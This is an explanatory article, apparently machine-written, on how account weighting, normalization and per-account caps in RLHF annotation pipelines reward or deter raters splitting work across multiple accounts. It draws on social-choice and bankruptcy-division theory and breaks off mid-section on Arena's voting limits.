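# How per-annotator weighting and normalization in RLHF data pipelines reward creating extra accounts

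## Where a rater's identity enters the training of a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, especially the large language models behind chatbots, on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it because most people can recognise a helpful answer, though hardly anyone can write a formula for one. The method needs thousands of judgments and therefore many people, whom developers usually hire through outside firms.

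A rater, also called an "annotator" or "labeler" in the literature, is a person who judges model outputs. An account is an identity in the data pipeline. Each rater usually has one account, but when a rater has several, the pipeline may treat each account as a separate person, with its own equal weight or its own quota of work. A rater with four accounts can then have more influence on the finished model than a colleague who did the same work under one account.

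Whether that happens depends on where the pipeline uses identity. The simplest pipeline never uses it.

### From a comparison to a trained model

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides RLHF into four steps. First, raters compare or rank outputs. If more than one rater judged the same outputs, the developer combines their judgments, for instance by majority vote. The developer then uses the results to train a reward model, which scores any response. Finally, the developer uses those scores to fine-tune the language model so that it tends to produce higher-scoring responses. Some related methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but the developer must still decide whose comparisons count.

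In the most common set-up a rater reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. To get from picks to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula that turns a difference between two scores into a probability. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an introductory book, gives it in this form:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

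Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it.

Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible. For N comparisons, each with a prompt x, a chosen response c and a rejected response d, the quantity to minimise is the pooled loss:

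L = −(1/N) × Σ log σ( r(x, c) − r(x, d) )

The standard pooled objective for training a reward model sums over the whole dataset. Each record holds a prompt, a winning response and a losing response, but does not identify the person who chose between them. Raj (2026) states in *PEBS* that this objective drops the annotator index, the subscript that would mark whose judgment it was. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) also omit annotator identity from their formal model of RLHF, where the training algorithm has no access even to the number of annotators.

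Suppose the dataset holds 100 comparisons of responses A and B, and 60 favour A. If the reward model can fit these data exactly, the loss is smallest where σ(r_A − r_B) = 0.6, so A's reward is higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The result is the same whether the 60 choices came from 60 people or from one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes loss functions as implicit aggregation rules. On that reading, the pooled loss is an election in which people get one ballot for each comparison they complete.

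A developer who wants to weight accounts differently has to put the account index back into the loss. The direct way is to multiply each term of the sum by a weight that depends on the account. The account weight function w(n) is the total weight of an account that made n judgments. In the plain pooled loss, w(n) = n.

### Where pipelines put the index back

A rater's identity can matter as early as task assignment, when someone decides how much work each account may do. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset on how AI agents should handle personal information, allowed each annotator a single submission of six samples, and so drew on 599 annotators from the crowdwork site Prolific. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which presents the Community Alignment dataset, allowed far more work per annotator. Its 3,603 annotators made a median of 67 comparisons each, with a long tail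 of people who did far more. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, and the busiest completed 249. If comparisons per conversation were roughly constant, then even if nobody had set a weight, the pooled loss would count the busiest annotator nearly ten times as heavily as the median one.

Papers describe filtering more readily than any other use of a rater's identity. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), about 200 candidates took an assessment and 70 stayed on. Coyne reports that OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project selected annotators partly by their agreement with the researchers' rankings, with a soft cutoff at 75%. Anthropic's work from the same year did not filter on agreement and banned only a few workers for very poor data. Such filters rely on each account's record, so a person with two accounts is assessed separately on each.

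Such filters may also not single out bad raters well. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares the scores that the same annotator gave to pairs of similar prompts in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, and counts a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. The typical annotator was routinely inconsistent by this measure. A strict consistency filter would therefore affect many ordinary raters and give them a reason to keep a spare account.

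Explicit weighting by person appears mostly in reform proposals. Coyne describes "jury learning", a 2022 method by Gordon and colleagues that models each annotator separately and lets the developer choose which people or groups determine the result, and in what proportion.

Rescaling applies when raters give scores. Some people use the whole of a 100-point scale and others stay near the top, so a 70 from one rater may express the same opinion as a 90 from another. Per-rater normalization rescales each account's scores by that account's own statistics before pooling them. Raj addresses the same problem by correcting the outputs of a finished reward model, fitting a slope and an offset for each rater and pulling both toward the population average, most strongly for raters with little data. On PRISM, which publishes stable annotator IDs, this cut the error in predicting raters' scores by 8.58%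 compared with one correction for everybody. Raj's correction leaves the reward model unchanged, whereas normalization before pooling alters what the model learns.

The last place a rater's identity enters is the aggregation of several judgments on one item. Many pipelines collect only one judgment per item, so they have nothing to aggregate. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, a dataset with 227 annotators and four judgments for every comparison, and keeps one of the four at random in its training data to imitate typical RLHF collection. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) required three to five independent annotators per sample, each scoring from −3 to 3, and kept the three scores that agreed most. It discarded the sample if those three differed by more than two points, and otherwise averaged them and rounded the result. This procedure depends on each account belonging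 to a different person. If one rater held three of the five accounts on an item and gave the same score from each, the procedure would keep those three scores and discard any dissenting score from the other two people.

### What the large laboratories disclose

Most of these details come from public datasets, whose makers want others to use them. The large laboratories publish little about their own pipelines. Coyne finds that technical reports often give partial or implicit reasons for such design choices, or none. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review in which most major RLHF papers gave no statistics on agreement between annotators, which are more basic than any details about weights.

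*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, and training data was among the most opaque topics. The indicators cover where new human-generated data came from, what instructions the workers received and how the company paid them. None directly covers how much one annotator's judgments count, so a company could earn a perfect score without disclosing it.

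Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked internal documents to show that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, traced the vendors of human data work and found that Amazon appears to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Vendors often hold the annotators' accounts, so a person who works for two vendors can look like two annotators to the laboratory without having deceived either vendor. The laboratory can join the two records only if it gets enough personal information to match them.

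### Splitting, and an example to measure it by

Splitting means spreading one rater's work over several accounts. Its gain is measured using the rater's labour budget and influence share. The labour budget is the total number of judgments the rater can make across all their accounts. The influence share is the total weight of those accounts divided by the total weight of all raters.

Suppose 100 raters make 120 comparisons each, producing a dataset of 12,000. This workload is a little under twice the Community Alignment median. If each rater uses one account, each has a 1% share of influence under any rule that treats equal workloads equally. Now suppose one rater opens three more accounts and makes 30 comparisons from each of the four, with the same total work and the same opinions. The pipeline now has 103 accounts, 99 with 120 comparisons and four with 30. The rater's share now depends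 on how much weight an account with 30 comparisons gets relative to one with 120.

Splitting a rater's judgments across accounts makes contradictions harder to detect, even in a pipeline without weights. The consistency analysis in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* can compare a judgment only with others from the same account. A rater's 120 judgments form 7,140 pairs to check in one account but only 1,740 if split evenly across four, so the analysis can't detect about three quarters of the rater's possible contradictions.

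The literature on "clone-robust" methods deals with duplicated alternatives. Procaccia and colleagues reduce the weight of near-identical responses, and *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies companies that enter copies of one model in a public ranking. Robustness to duplicated alternatives does not protect against a rater with four accounts, because splitting an account duplicates the rater.

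### Steering the model and earning more pay

People may want extra accounts to steer the model toward their own views or to make more money. A weighting rule can raise or remove the first incentive because it changes how much influence a person gains from extra accounts. People who want money care instead about access to paid tasks. The vendor for Community Alignment, for example, set hourly rates in advance by country and education, so a worker on such terms earns the same whatever weight the developer later gives the data.

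There is clear evidence that some people use extra accounts for pay. *Scams and Shadow Workers*, by AlgorithmWatch, documents a black market in annotation accounts, organised largely through Facebook and WhatsApp groups. Workers in countries with low rates buy or borrow accounts registered in richer ones, and often split the wage with the registered owner. One man in Kenya who said he managed a team of such workers complained that the annotation company Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* reports that workers also keep several accounts in case one is suspended. None of the cases in the AlgorithmWatch investigation involves an attempt to change a model's views.

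A pipeline that gives every account equal weight will amplify the opinions of a worker with four accounts, even if the worker doesn't care about influence. A weighting rule that removes this extra influence won't affect the black market in accounts, because nobody there was seeking influence. Several people can also share one account. AlgorithmWatch notes that family members may do this in online gig work, in which case a pipeline treats them as one rater.

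### Fixed labour and additional judgments

The rater in the running example made 120 comparisons, all they had time for, both before and after splitting their account. A weighting rule is split-proof if a rater with a fixed labour budget never gains influence share by dividing their work among several accounts. It is merge-proof if raters never gain influence share by pooling their work in one account.

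A rule faces a much harder test when each new account also adds new judgments. Suppose each of the four accounts makes 120 comparisons. The dataset grows to 12,360, and 480 of those come from one person. A rule is false-name-proof if no one ever gains by taking part under extra identities, even in a case like this. The plain pooled loss is split-proof, since 120 comparisons carry the same total weight however the rater divides them among accounts, but it is not false-name-proof, because here the rater's share rises from 1% to 3.9%.

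The harder notion comes from the theory of auctions and elections. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, give the example of a majority vote in which one person prefers A and two prefer B. The supporter of A registers two more identities, votes three times and wins. With one identity each, the same vote is strategyproof, meaning that no one gains by misreporting a preference, so protection against lying does not bring protection against extra names. (The usual formal definition of false-name-proofness includes strategyproofness, which makes it stricter still.)

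In an online election, each new identity brings a new vote that takes almost no effort to cast. Annotation is different as long as a comparison takes a person's time, which is why split-proof rules are worth studying separately even when they fail the harder test. But the amount of labour isn't always fixed. An account holder can hire other people to do the tasks, as AlgorithmWatch found. A rater can also use a machine to do the judging. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do their training work. For a rater who does that, 480 comparisons take little more effort than 120, and a guarantee that assumes fixed labour no longer applies.

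## Equal weight per comparison, equal weight per rater, and the rules between them

Under the plain pooled loss, a rater who does twice the work has twice the influence. A developer who objects to this can correct it with one factor in front of each term. If account i made n_i comparisons, the weighted loss is

L_w = −(1/W) × Σ_i [ w(n_i) / n_i ] × Σ_j log σ( r(x_ij, c_ij) − r(x_ij, d_ij) )

The inner sum runs over the comparisons from account i, and W is the sum of all account weights. The comparisons in an account share its weight equally, so each counts w(n)/n.

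Setting w(n) = n makes that factor 1 everywhere, which gives the pooled loss. Setting w(n) = 1 divides each account's summed loss by its number of comparisons, so the whole expression becomes an average of per-account averages. Giving every rater equal weight is therefore the same rule as averaging the loss within each rater first, whether it is coded as sample weights or as a two-stage mean.

The choice between the two settings can reverse a result. In the earlier example, response A won 60 of 100 comparisons against response B, and its score came out 0.41 higher. If a single account made all 60 choices for A, and 40 accounts made one choice each for B, then w(n) = 1 gives A one of 41 equal votes. The loss is then smallest when B's score is ln(40), or about 3.69, higher than A's, and the model predicts that a rater would choose B about 98% of the time.

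Researchers already weight training data for other reasons. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) uses reward modelling as its test case because preference data are noisy and come from many sources. Its training examples are not indexed by account either.

### The case for an equal voice

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take as their objective how well the finished model serves each labeler, averaged over all labelers with equal weight. They assume that the labelers represent the population whose preferences the developer wants to follow. On that assumption, the argument for equal weight is the same as in polling, where a person who answers more questions doesn't represent more people. How much a rater works depends on things like spare time and the vendor's supply of tasks.

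Without equal weight per rater, prolific raters can dominate. If ten of 100 raters made 600 comparisons each and the other 90 made 67 each, the ten would have about half the influence under the pooled loss. The gap between those workloads is close to the ratio between the busiest and the median annotator in the Community Alignment dataset, though a real dataset may have far fewer than ten people at the top. The extra influence matters only if busy raters judge differently from the rest.

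Account weights can change the result. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, which amounts to giving those accounts a weight of zero. The majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They selected annotators by consistency, so these figures don't show what reweighting by volume would do.

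Giving every account equal total weight has a drawback even when everyone is honest. If one account made a single comparison and another made 120, the single comparison counts as much as the 120 combined, so one careless click can cancel 120 considered judgments. Equal weighting also gives anyone who opens a second account a second full vote.

### Votes on items and averages of models

A pipeline can give accounts equal influence without applying a weight w(n). In the formal model of Procaccia and colleagues, each query goes to one annotator chosen uniformly at random, so every account gets the same number of comparisons on average and has the same expected influence on the pooled loss. A rater with four of 103 accounts would receive 3.88% of the queries, but would have to answer about 466 of the 12,000 to keep that share. Under w(n) = 1, the same four accounts get 3.88% with the original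 120 comparisons.

Many pipelines instead collect several judgments on each item and train on the majority label. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as standard practice. Each account has one vote per item, so splitting work across accounts helps a rater only if several of those accounts receive the same item, which rarely happens by chance. With three votes per item, the 12,000 comparisons in the running example would cover 4,000 items. If items were assigned randomly, four accounts with 30 comparisons each would share only one or two items.

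A rater who can influence which items their accounts are assigned does better, but only when the other voters tend to agree with each other against the rater. Suppose the rater always wants response B to win and can either vote once on each of 120 items or use two accounts to vote twice on 60 of them. If each of the other voters has a 90% chance of preferring A, B should win a majority on about 23 of the 120 items with single votes and about 62 with double votes. If the others choose at random, B should win about 90 either way, because a second vote adds little on items that B would probably have won with one.

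Some degree of consensus is common. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, two public datasets, after setting aside items on which nobody had more than a slight preference. A second vote would be worth having on many of the remaining items. *ResponseRank* describes how MultiPref takes two of the four votes on each pair from experts with a graduate degree in the subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers. This limits the damage, because someone with only crowdworker accounts can at best force a tie.

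Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on every annotator's label separately, without first taking a majority vote. On MultiPref pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, the model trained on majority labels gave its preferred response a 79% chance of winning, compared with 67% for the model trained on all labels. When a rater captures the majority on an item, the majority label leaves out any dissenting votes, but those votes still lower the score if the dataset keeps every label.

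A third design fits a separate reward model for each rater and then combines the models. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) represents each rater's reward function as a weighted mix of a few shared functions and treats the resulting models as candidates for a jury. A rater with four accounts would appear four times among the candidates.

Averaging such models differs from averaging losses within raters, because the average of several score differences isn't the score difference that fits the average choice rate. Averaging the models gives more weight to strong or unusually consistent preferences. Suppose nine raters choose A over B 40% of the time and a tenth chooses A 99% of the time. Averaging the losses puts A's winning rate at 45.9%, so B leads. Averaging the ten fitted models puts A ahead by 0.09 points, because the tenth rater's score difference of 4.6 points outweighs the nine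 small differences in B's favor.

Besides adding votes, splitting then makes each account smaller and so more likely to look unanimous by luck. If an account always chose A, no finite score difference fits best, because a larger one always fits slightly better. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume reward functions of limited size, which prevents an infinite score. They also combine raters by a median instead of a mean, an approach covered later with other robust methods.

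### When splitting pays

For the weighted loss, let x be the total weight of a rater's accounts and R the total weight of everyone else's. The rater's share of influence is x/(x + R), which rises with x as long as R is above zero. A rule therefore rewards splitting exactly when splitting increases x.

Take a rater with a labour budget of a + b comparisons. One account gives x = w(a + b), and two accounts give x = w(a) + w(b). If w(a + b) is at least w(a) + w(b) for all positive whole numbers a and b, no split into two accounts can help. Nor can a split into three or more, because merging the accounts again, two at a time, never lowers the total. If the inequality fails for even one pair of numbers, a rater with that budget gains by splitting it that way. A rule is therefore split-proof exactly when

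w(a + b) ≥ w(a) + w(b) for all a and b.

Merging is the same change in the other direction. Two raters who pool a and b comparisons in one account replace w(a) + w(b) with w(a + b), and their joint share can't rise if the second quantity is never larger. A rule is merge-proof exactly when

w(a + b) ≤ w(a) + w(b) for all a and b.

Only weighting accounts in proportion to their number of comparisons is both split-proof and merge-proof. A rule with both properties must satisfy both inequalities, so w(a + b) = w(a) + w(b). An account with n comparisons therefore has the same weight as n accounts with one comparison each, so w(n) = n × w(1). The constant w(1) multiplies every account's weight, so it cancels out when calculating each account's share of the total.

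Economists reached this result decades ago through bankruptcy law. When a firm owes more than it has, its creditors must share what is left, and a creditor may try to gain by splitting one claim into several. O'Neill (1980), in *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud*, showed that proportional division is the only rule that removes the gain from both merging and splitting claims, given some background conditions such as equal treatment of equal claims. de Frutos (1999), in *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem*, proved that those conditions are unnecessary, since any rule that resists merging and splitting already treats equal claims equally.

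de Frutos gives an example of what can happen otherwise. Four creditors claim 100, 200, 300 and 400 from a firm with 400 left. A rule from the Talmud pays them equal amounts in such a case, except that nobody gets more than half their claim, so the creditor with the largest claim receives 125. If that creditor presents two claims of 200, the payments are 87.5 each, or 175 in total.

Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005) showed in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations* that the result holds even if a rule only has to prevent gains from merging two claims into one or dividing one into two. Calleja et al. (2022) found in *Non-manipulability by clones in bankruptcy problems* that when claims are whole numbers or fractions, preventing gains from merging and splitting among identical claimants is enough to single out the proportional rule. Comparison counts are whole numbers,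 so a developer who worries only about even splits, such as 120 comparisons into four accounts of 30, is still limited to the proportional rule.

Ju and colleagues also identify the weakness of equal weight per account. Equal division is immune to claimants shifting claims among themselves as long as the list of claimants is fixed, but it fails once people can add names to the list. A developer who could verify that every account belongs to a different person could safely use w(n) = 1, and moving comparisons between accounts would achieve nothing.

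Even if an account's weight can depend on how much everyone else has done, equal weight per comparison is the only rule that ignores account names and gives raters no gain from splitting or merging accounts. This follows from work on Bitcoin, where "miners" contribute computing power and receive rewards through accounts that anyone can open. Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, consider every rule that maps the full list of contributions to a list of rewards. They prove that only the proportional rule ignores account names, hands out the whole reward, and leaves miners nothing to gain from splitting or merging. The theorem carries over to raters because their shares of influence also add up to one.

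The proof starts with the case where every account has contributed one unit and all must receive the same reward. It then compares an account with h units to h accounts with one unit each. If the large account received more than its proportional reward, the owners of the small accounts would merge them, and if it received less, its owner would split it. Repeating the comparison for each larger account shows that rewards must be proportional to contributions.

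Chen and colleagues argue that Bitcoin miners pool their computing power because each reward goes to a single winner, which makes income unpredictable. They prove that no single-winner rule can stop risk-averse miners from merging. Paying every miner a fixed fraction of each reward removes this motive. A weighted loss also divides influence in fixed fractions, so raters don't have the same motive to merge, though they may still share an account for convenience.

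### What splitting gains in the running example

The table shows how one rater's share in the running example changes from its initial 1% while the other 99 raters each keep one account with 120 comparisons. The percentages are calculated from the definitions, not taken from a published source.

| Account weight w(n) | Four accounts of 30 | 120 accounts of 1 | One account of 480 | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
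| n | 1% | 1% | 3.88% | split-proof and merge-proof |
| 1 | 3.88% | 54.8% | 1% | merge-proof |
| √n | 1.98% | 9.96% | 1.98% | merge-proof |
| n/(n + 30) | 2.46% | 4.66% | 1.17% | merge-proof |
| n if n is at least 50, otherwise 0 | 0% | 0% | 3.88% | split-proof |
| n² | 0.25% | 0.01% | 13.9% | split-proof |

A rater can exploit equal weight per rater further than the four-account example shows. If the rater opens a separate account for each of their 120 comparisons, those accounts outnumber the 99 honest ones and hold more than half of the influence, though the rater does no more work than anyone else. A vendor should notice 120 accounts with one comparison each, but the weight function alone does nothing to prevent this.

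The square root is a compromise without much theory behind it. Splitting into m equal accounts multiplies a rater's weight by √m, so four accounts double it. Chen and colleagues use the square root as their example of a rule that resists merging but not splitting, and n² as their example of one that resists splitting but not merging. Under n², two raters who merge their accounts raise their joint share from 2% to 3.92%. A developer who chose n² to discourage extra accounts would instead encourage raters to share one, and would give a rater with four times the usual workload 13.9% of the influence.

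### Weights from a random-effects model

A statistical argument for the weight n/(n + 30) comes from a random-effects model, which treats each rater's opinion as a random draw from a population. Suppose the developer wants to know the population's average view, μ, on some question, such as how much better responses are with a list than without one. Rater j's true view is μ + u_j, where u_j is that rater's deviation from the average and has variance τ² across raters. Each judgment adds independent noise with variance σ².

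The mean of n judgments from one rater then has variance

τ² + σ²/n

More judgments reduce the noise, but they can't reduce τ², because they all come from the same person. To estimate μ as precisely as possible from independent means, a statistician weights each one by the inverse of its variance:

1/(τ² + σ²/n) = (1/τ²) × n/(n + σ²/τ²)

The factor 1/τ² is the same for every account and drops out of the shares. That leaves w(n) = n/(n + k), with k = σ²/τ². The running example uses k = 30, which means that a single judgment's noise has 30 times the variance of raters' true opinions. (The derivation is exact for averages of numerical scores with equal noise. For pairwise choices it is an approximation, since the noise depends on how evenly matched the responses are.)

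Both simpler rules are limits of the formula. If raters hardly differ, τ² is close to zero, k is very large and the weight is almost proportional to n. If they differ greatly, k is close to zero and the weights are almost equal. Raters differ greatly when they disagree about values, which is when the case for an equal voice is strongest and a rater has the most reason to want extra influence. In the running example, the share from four accounts rises from 1.59% at k = 120 to 2.46% at k = 30, and approaches 3.88% as k goes to zero.

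The gain from splitting is limited because the total weight of n comparisons stays below n/k, however finely a rater divides them among accounts. For 120 comparisons at k = 30, that limit is 4, compared with a weight of 0.8 for a single account. This is why 120 tiny accounts get only 4.66% here. These weights are a far better defence than w(n) = 1, but their derivation doesn't hold when a rater splits, because it treats each account's deviation u_j as a separate draw from the population. Four accounts with one owner share one deviation, so the formula counts a single opinion as four independent pieces of evidence.

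Raj uses the same mathematics for a different purpose, to correct for a rater's personal use of the scale. Raj multiplies the rater's own estimate by τ²/(τ² + V), where V is the estimate's sampling variance and falls in proportion to 1/n, and gives the remaining weight to the population average. This factor also equals n divided by n plus a constant, but it sets how much Raj relies on a rater's data to estimate that rater's scale use, not how much the rater influences the shared model. To estimate the population average, Raj weights each rater's estimated slope by 1/V, which is proportional to n if raters see a similar spread of responses.

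### Requiring a minimum number of comparisons

A developer can also ignore accounts with too few comparisons. If accounts with fewer than 50 comparisons get no weight, and the rest are weighted in proportion to their number of comparisons, the rater with four accounts of 30 comparisons each loses all influence. Splitting an account never increases a rater's influence under this rule, because it can only push some of the comparisons below the threshold.

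A minimum protects much less when accounts have equal weight. If every account with at least 50 comparisons counts once, the rater can open two accounts with 60 comparisons each and hold 1.98% of the total weight. In general, a rater can keep one full vote for each time they can complete the minimum. Raj's analysis of the PRISM dataset required at least six observations per person, which kept 1,394 of 1,396 participants. The filter's purpose was to make the individual estimates usable. If it were used to protect equal votes, someone with 120 observations could keep 20 accounts.

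The bankruptcy literature has a smoother version, which subtracts the same amount from every claim and pays the remainder. For accounts, this corresponds to w(n) = n − m, or zero if n is below m. De Frutos shows that the rule resists splitting. With m = 50, for example, one account with 120 comparisons has a weight of 70, while two accounts with 60 each have a combined weight of 20, because the deduction applies to each account. Yin, Calleja and Izquierdo Aznar (2026) derive this rule from immunity to splitting together with other conditions, and derive its mirror image, equal payments up to the size of each claim, from immunity to merging. The mirror image corresponds to a cap on comparisons per account.

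Requiring a minimum number of comparisons excludes honest raters. Half of the annotators in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons or fewer, so a minimum of 68 would exclude half of them. PrivacyAlign let each person judge only six samples, so any higher minimum would leave no data. A minimum also gives raters a reason to share an account, since two people with 40 comparisons each could together pass a minimum of 50 that neither can reach alone. A minimum therefore suits a small workforce with steady hours much better than a broad public sample, where the case for an equal voice is strongest.

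### Influence in proportion to labour

Proportional weight avoids all these side effects, and a developer who cares only about splitting should use it. Its drawback is that whoever does the most labelling gets the most influence. If the other 99 raters make 120 comparisons each, someone with a single account can get 10% of the influence by making 1,320 comparisons, or half by making 11,880.

At one comparison a minute, reaching the second figure would take a person 198 hours, or about five weeks of full-time work. A rater who passes the comparisons to a language model, as some of OpenAI's contractors did, could finish far sooner and could tell the model which kinds of response to prefer.

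Equal weight per rater has the opposite weakness. A machine that submits 11,880 comparisons through one account still has only 1% of the influence, but each additional account adds another rater's share. The choice between w(n) = n and w(n) = 1 therefore depends partly on whether labour or accounts are expected to be harder to obtain. Equal weight is safer when a vendor checks identities well but can't tell whether a person or a machine did the work, while proportional weight is safer when accounts are easy to obtain and the work is supervised.

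If extra accounts and extra comparisons are both easy to produce, no choice of w(n) helps. When each of the rater's four accounts makes a full 120 comparisons, all 103 accounts have the same count and therefore the same weight, so the rater's share is 3.88% under every rule in the table. Limiting the number of comparisons per account would stop a machine from submitting thousands through one account, but the cap makes w(n) level off, which restores the gain from splitting comparisons across accounts.

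## Caps on how many comparisons one account may contribute

A cap is a compromise between equal weight per comparison and equal weight per rater. Each comparison counts in full until the account reaches a limit of C, and further comparisons add no weight, so an account with n comparisons has total weight w(n) = min(n, C). If C is 1, every account has the same weight. If C is higher than any account's total, the rule gives the plain pooled loss.

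A cap can help a lot when each rater has only one account. In the earlier example of ten prolific raters among 100, a cap of 67 comparisons per account cuts the ten's share of influence from about half to 10%, which is also their share of the workforce. But the cap gives each prolific rater a reason to open eight more accounts, because all 600 of that rater's comparisons would then count again.

### Why platforms set limits

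Platforms often use caps to get answers from more people. *Submitted responses*, a 2023 help page from the crowdwork platform Toloka, recommends a limit as low as one page of tasks per worker to achieve this. It suggests a much looser limit, such as 10% of all the tasks in a pool, to protect against robots. Toloka's *How to check Tokolers* lists surveys and logo selection as tasks that need many different workers, and describes a limit on daily earnings as an alternative.

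The case for variety among annotators is strongest when the tasks ask for opinions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* told annotators to follow their own opinion instead of an external standard, so more conversations from one busy annotator reveal nothing about anyone else's taste.

Other limits serve quality control. HumanSignal's *Project statuses explained* describes automatic pauses after a set number of tasks, so that someone can review the work before the annotator continues. Another crowd platform ties the number of jobs a worker can do each day to the worker's success rate, according to its help page *You've reached your daily limit*. Workers whose rate falls below 70% can continue only up to a maximum. A second account would help them if it started without the poor record.

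Fatigue is a weaker reason for a cap per account, because switching accounts doesn't make a person less tired. Developers can also reduce fatigue by changing the task. In *The urban right to AI* (2026), 18 participants made 42,235 comparisons between pairs of images over five two-week batches. Rating each pair on six criteria at once was tiring, so the researchers showed only three criteria at a time. With a cap of 120 comparisons per account, the study would have needed at least 352 people to collect the same number.

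### Limiting tasks, weight, speed or votes per item

Most crowd platforms limit how many tasks they give each worker. Workers on Neevo see no more tasks in a job once they reach its maximum. The annotation tool Label Studio (2025) added a setting that pauses users after a chosen number of tasks. Prolific's *How do I set single or multiple submissions for my study?* explains that researchers can let each participant take a study once, or several times up to a maximum. Prolific also warns that participants may be able to reopen a link to an outside survey, so even a single account may exceed its limit.

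A developer can instead apply the cap when weighting the finished data. With C = 60, a rater makes all 120 comparisons and each one gets half weight. The developer pays for twice as many comparisons as under a supply cap of 60, but the rater loses no work.

A rate limit restricts how much an account can do in a given period. At 60 comparisons a day, a rater with one account needs two days to make 120, and a second account saves only a day unless the job closes first. The limit is more of an obstacle to a machine, which at 120 comparisons a day would need 99 days to submit 11,880 from one account, but only one day from 99 accounts. Prolific has a softer version. According to its *Submissions guide*, how often people participate is a factor in who sees a study, so a little-used second account might see studies that a busy one does not.

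A limit of one judgment per item does not cap the total number of judgments an account can contribute. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowd-labour site that closed on September 30, 2026, let requesters choose how many workers could complete each task. CloudResearch's *Workers are Telling me they Cannot Take my Study. Why Not?* explains that each worker ID could accept a task only once, even if the worker ran out of time. The *Task Assignment* guide for Potato, an annotation tool, lists separate settings for judgments per item and items per annotator. By default, Potato collects three judgments per item and lets each annotator judge any number of items. A second account gets round a limit of one judgment per item whenever both accounts receive the same item.

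### Where the gain from splitting stops

Suppose a rater has a labour budget of N comparisons and holds k accounts, each with a cap of C. Together the accounts can contribute at most kC, and the rater can't make more than N, so the total that counts is

min(N, kC)

Each new account adds C until k reaches N/C. If N/C isn't a whole number, one last account adds the remainder, and after that further accounts add nothing. In the running example the other 99 raters have also reached the cap, so the rater's share of influence is

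min(N, kC) / ( min(N, kC) + 99C )

With a labour budget of N = 120 comparisons and a cap of C = 60 per account, a second account raises an annotator's share from 1% to 1.98%, and a third adds nothing. With C = 30, the share rises from 1% to 1.98% with two accounts, 2.94% with three and 3.88% with four, and further accounts add nothing. Under a cap, therefore, merging accounts never raises an annotator's share, but splitting does for anyone whose labour budget exceeds the cap.

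Even under the plain pooled loss, where splitting the same comparisons across accounts has no effect, a rater gains influence from a second account if the vendor limits the number of tasks per account. With a limit of 60, a rater with one account can supply only 60 comparisons, while a rater with two can supply 120 of 6,060, or 1.98%. If the developer recruits more people to bring the dataset back to 12,000 comparisons, the second account still doubles the rater's share, from 0.5% to 1%.

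A developer can choose a weighting rule that gives no advantage to extra accounts and still end up with a pipeline that rewards them, because the vendor's platform caps contributions per account. Under PrivacyAlign's limit of six samples per person, someone with four Prolific accounts could supply 24.

### Extra accounts for extra pay

A supply cap also limits what a rater can earn. According to Prolific's *Can I take a study multiple times?*, participants are paid for each submission until they reach the maximum. If each comparison pays p and each account is capped at C comparisons, a rater with k accounts and time for N comparisons earns p × min(N, kC). At 25 cents per comparison and a cap of 60, a rater with time for 120 earns $15 from one account and $30 from two.

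Even a rater who doesn't want to steer the model has this motive, and acting on it still doubles the rater's influence under the pooled loss. A cap applied only at the weighting stage doesn't create this motive, because the rater gets paid for all 120 comparisons either way.

A rater's motive to open another account after reaching a cap depends on what other work is available. Someone who can switch to another project at the same rate loses little. An unofficial copy of Outlier's *Contributor Facing FAQs* describes temporary limits on tasks per person in some projects and warns that other work may not be available. Outlier's *Community Guidelines* (2023) prohibit opening multiple accounts, buying or selling accounts, and artificially inflating pay. The black market that AlgorithmWatch documented shows that people break such rules for money. It is weaker evidence about caps, since many of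 those workers wanted access to countries with higher rates.

### Arena's limits on voting

Arena, formerly LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, is a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It ranks models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the votes, so each vote affects the ranking in the same way that a comparison affects a reward model's pooled loss. Voters aren't paid, so the main reason to want a second account is to steer the ranking.

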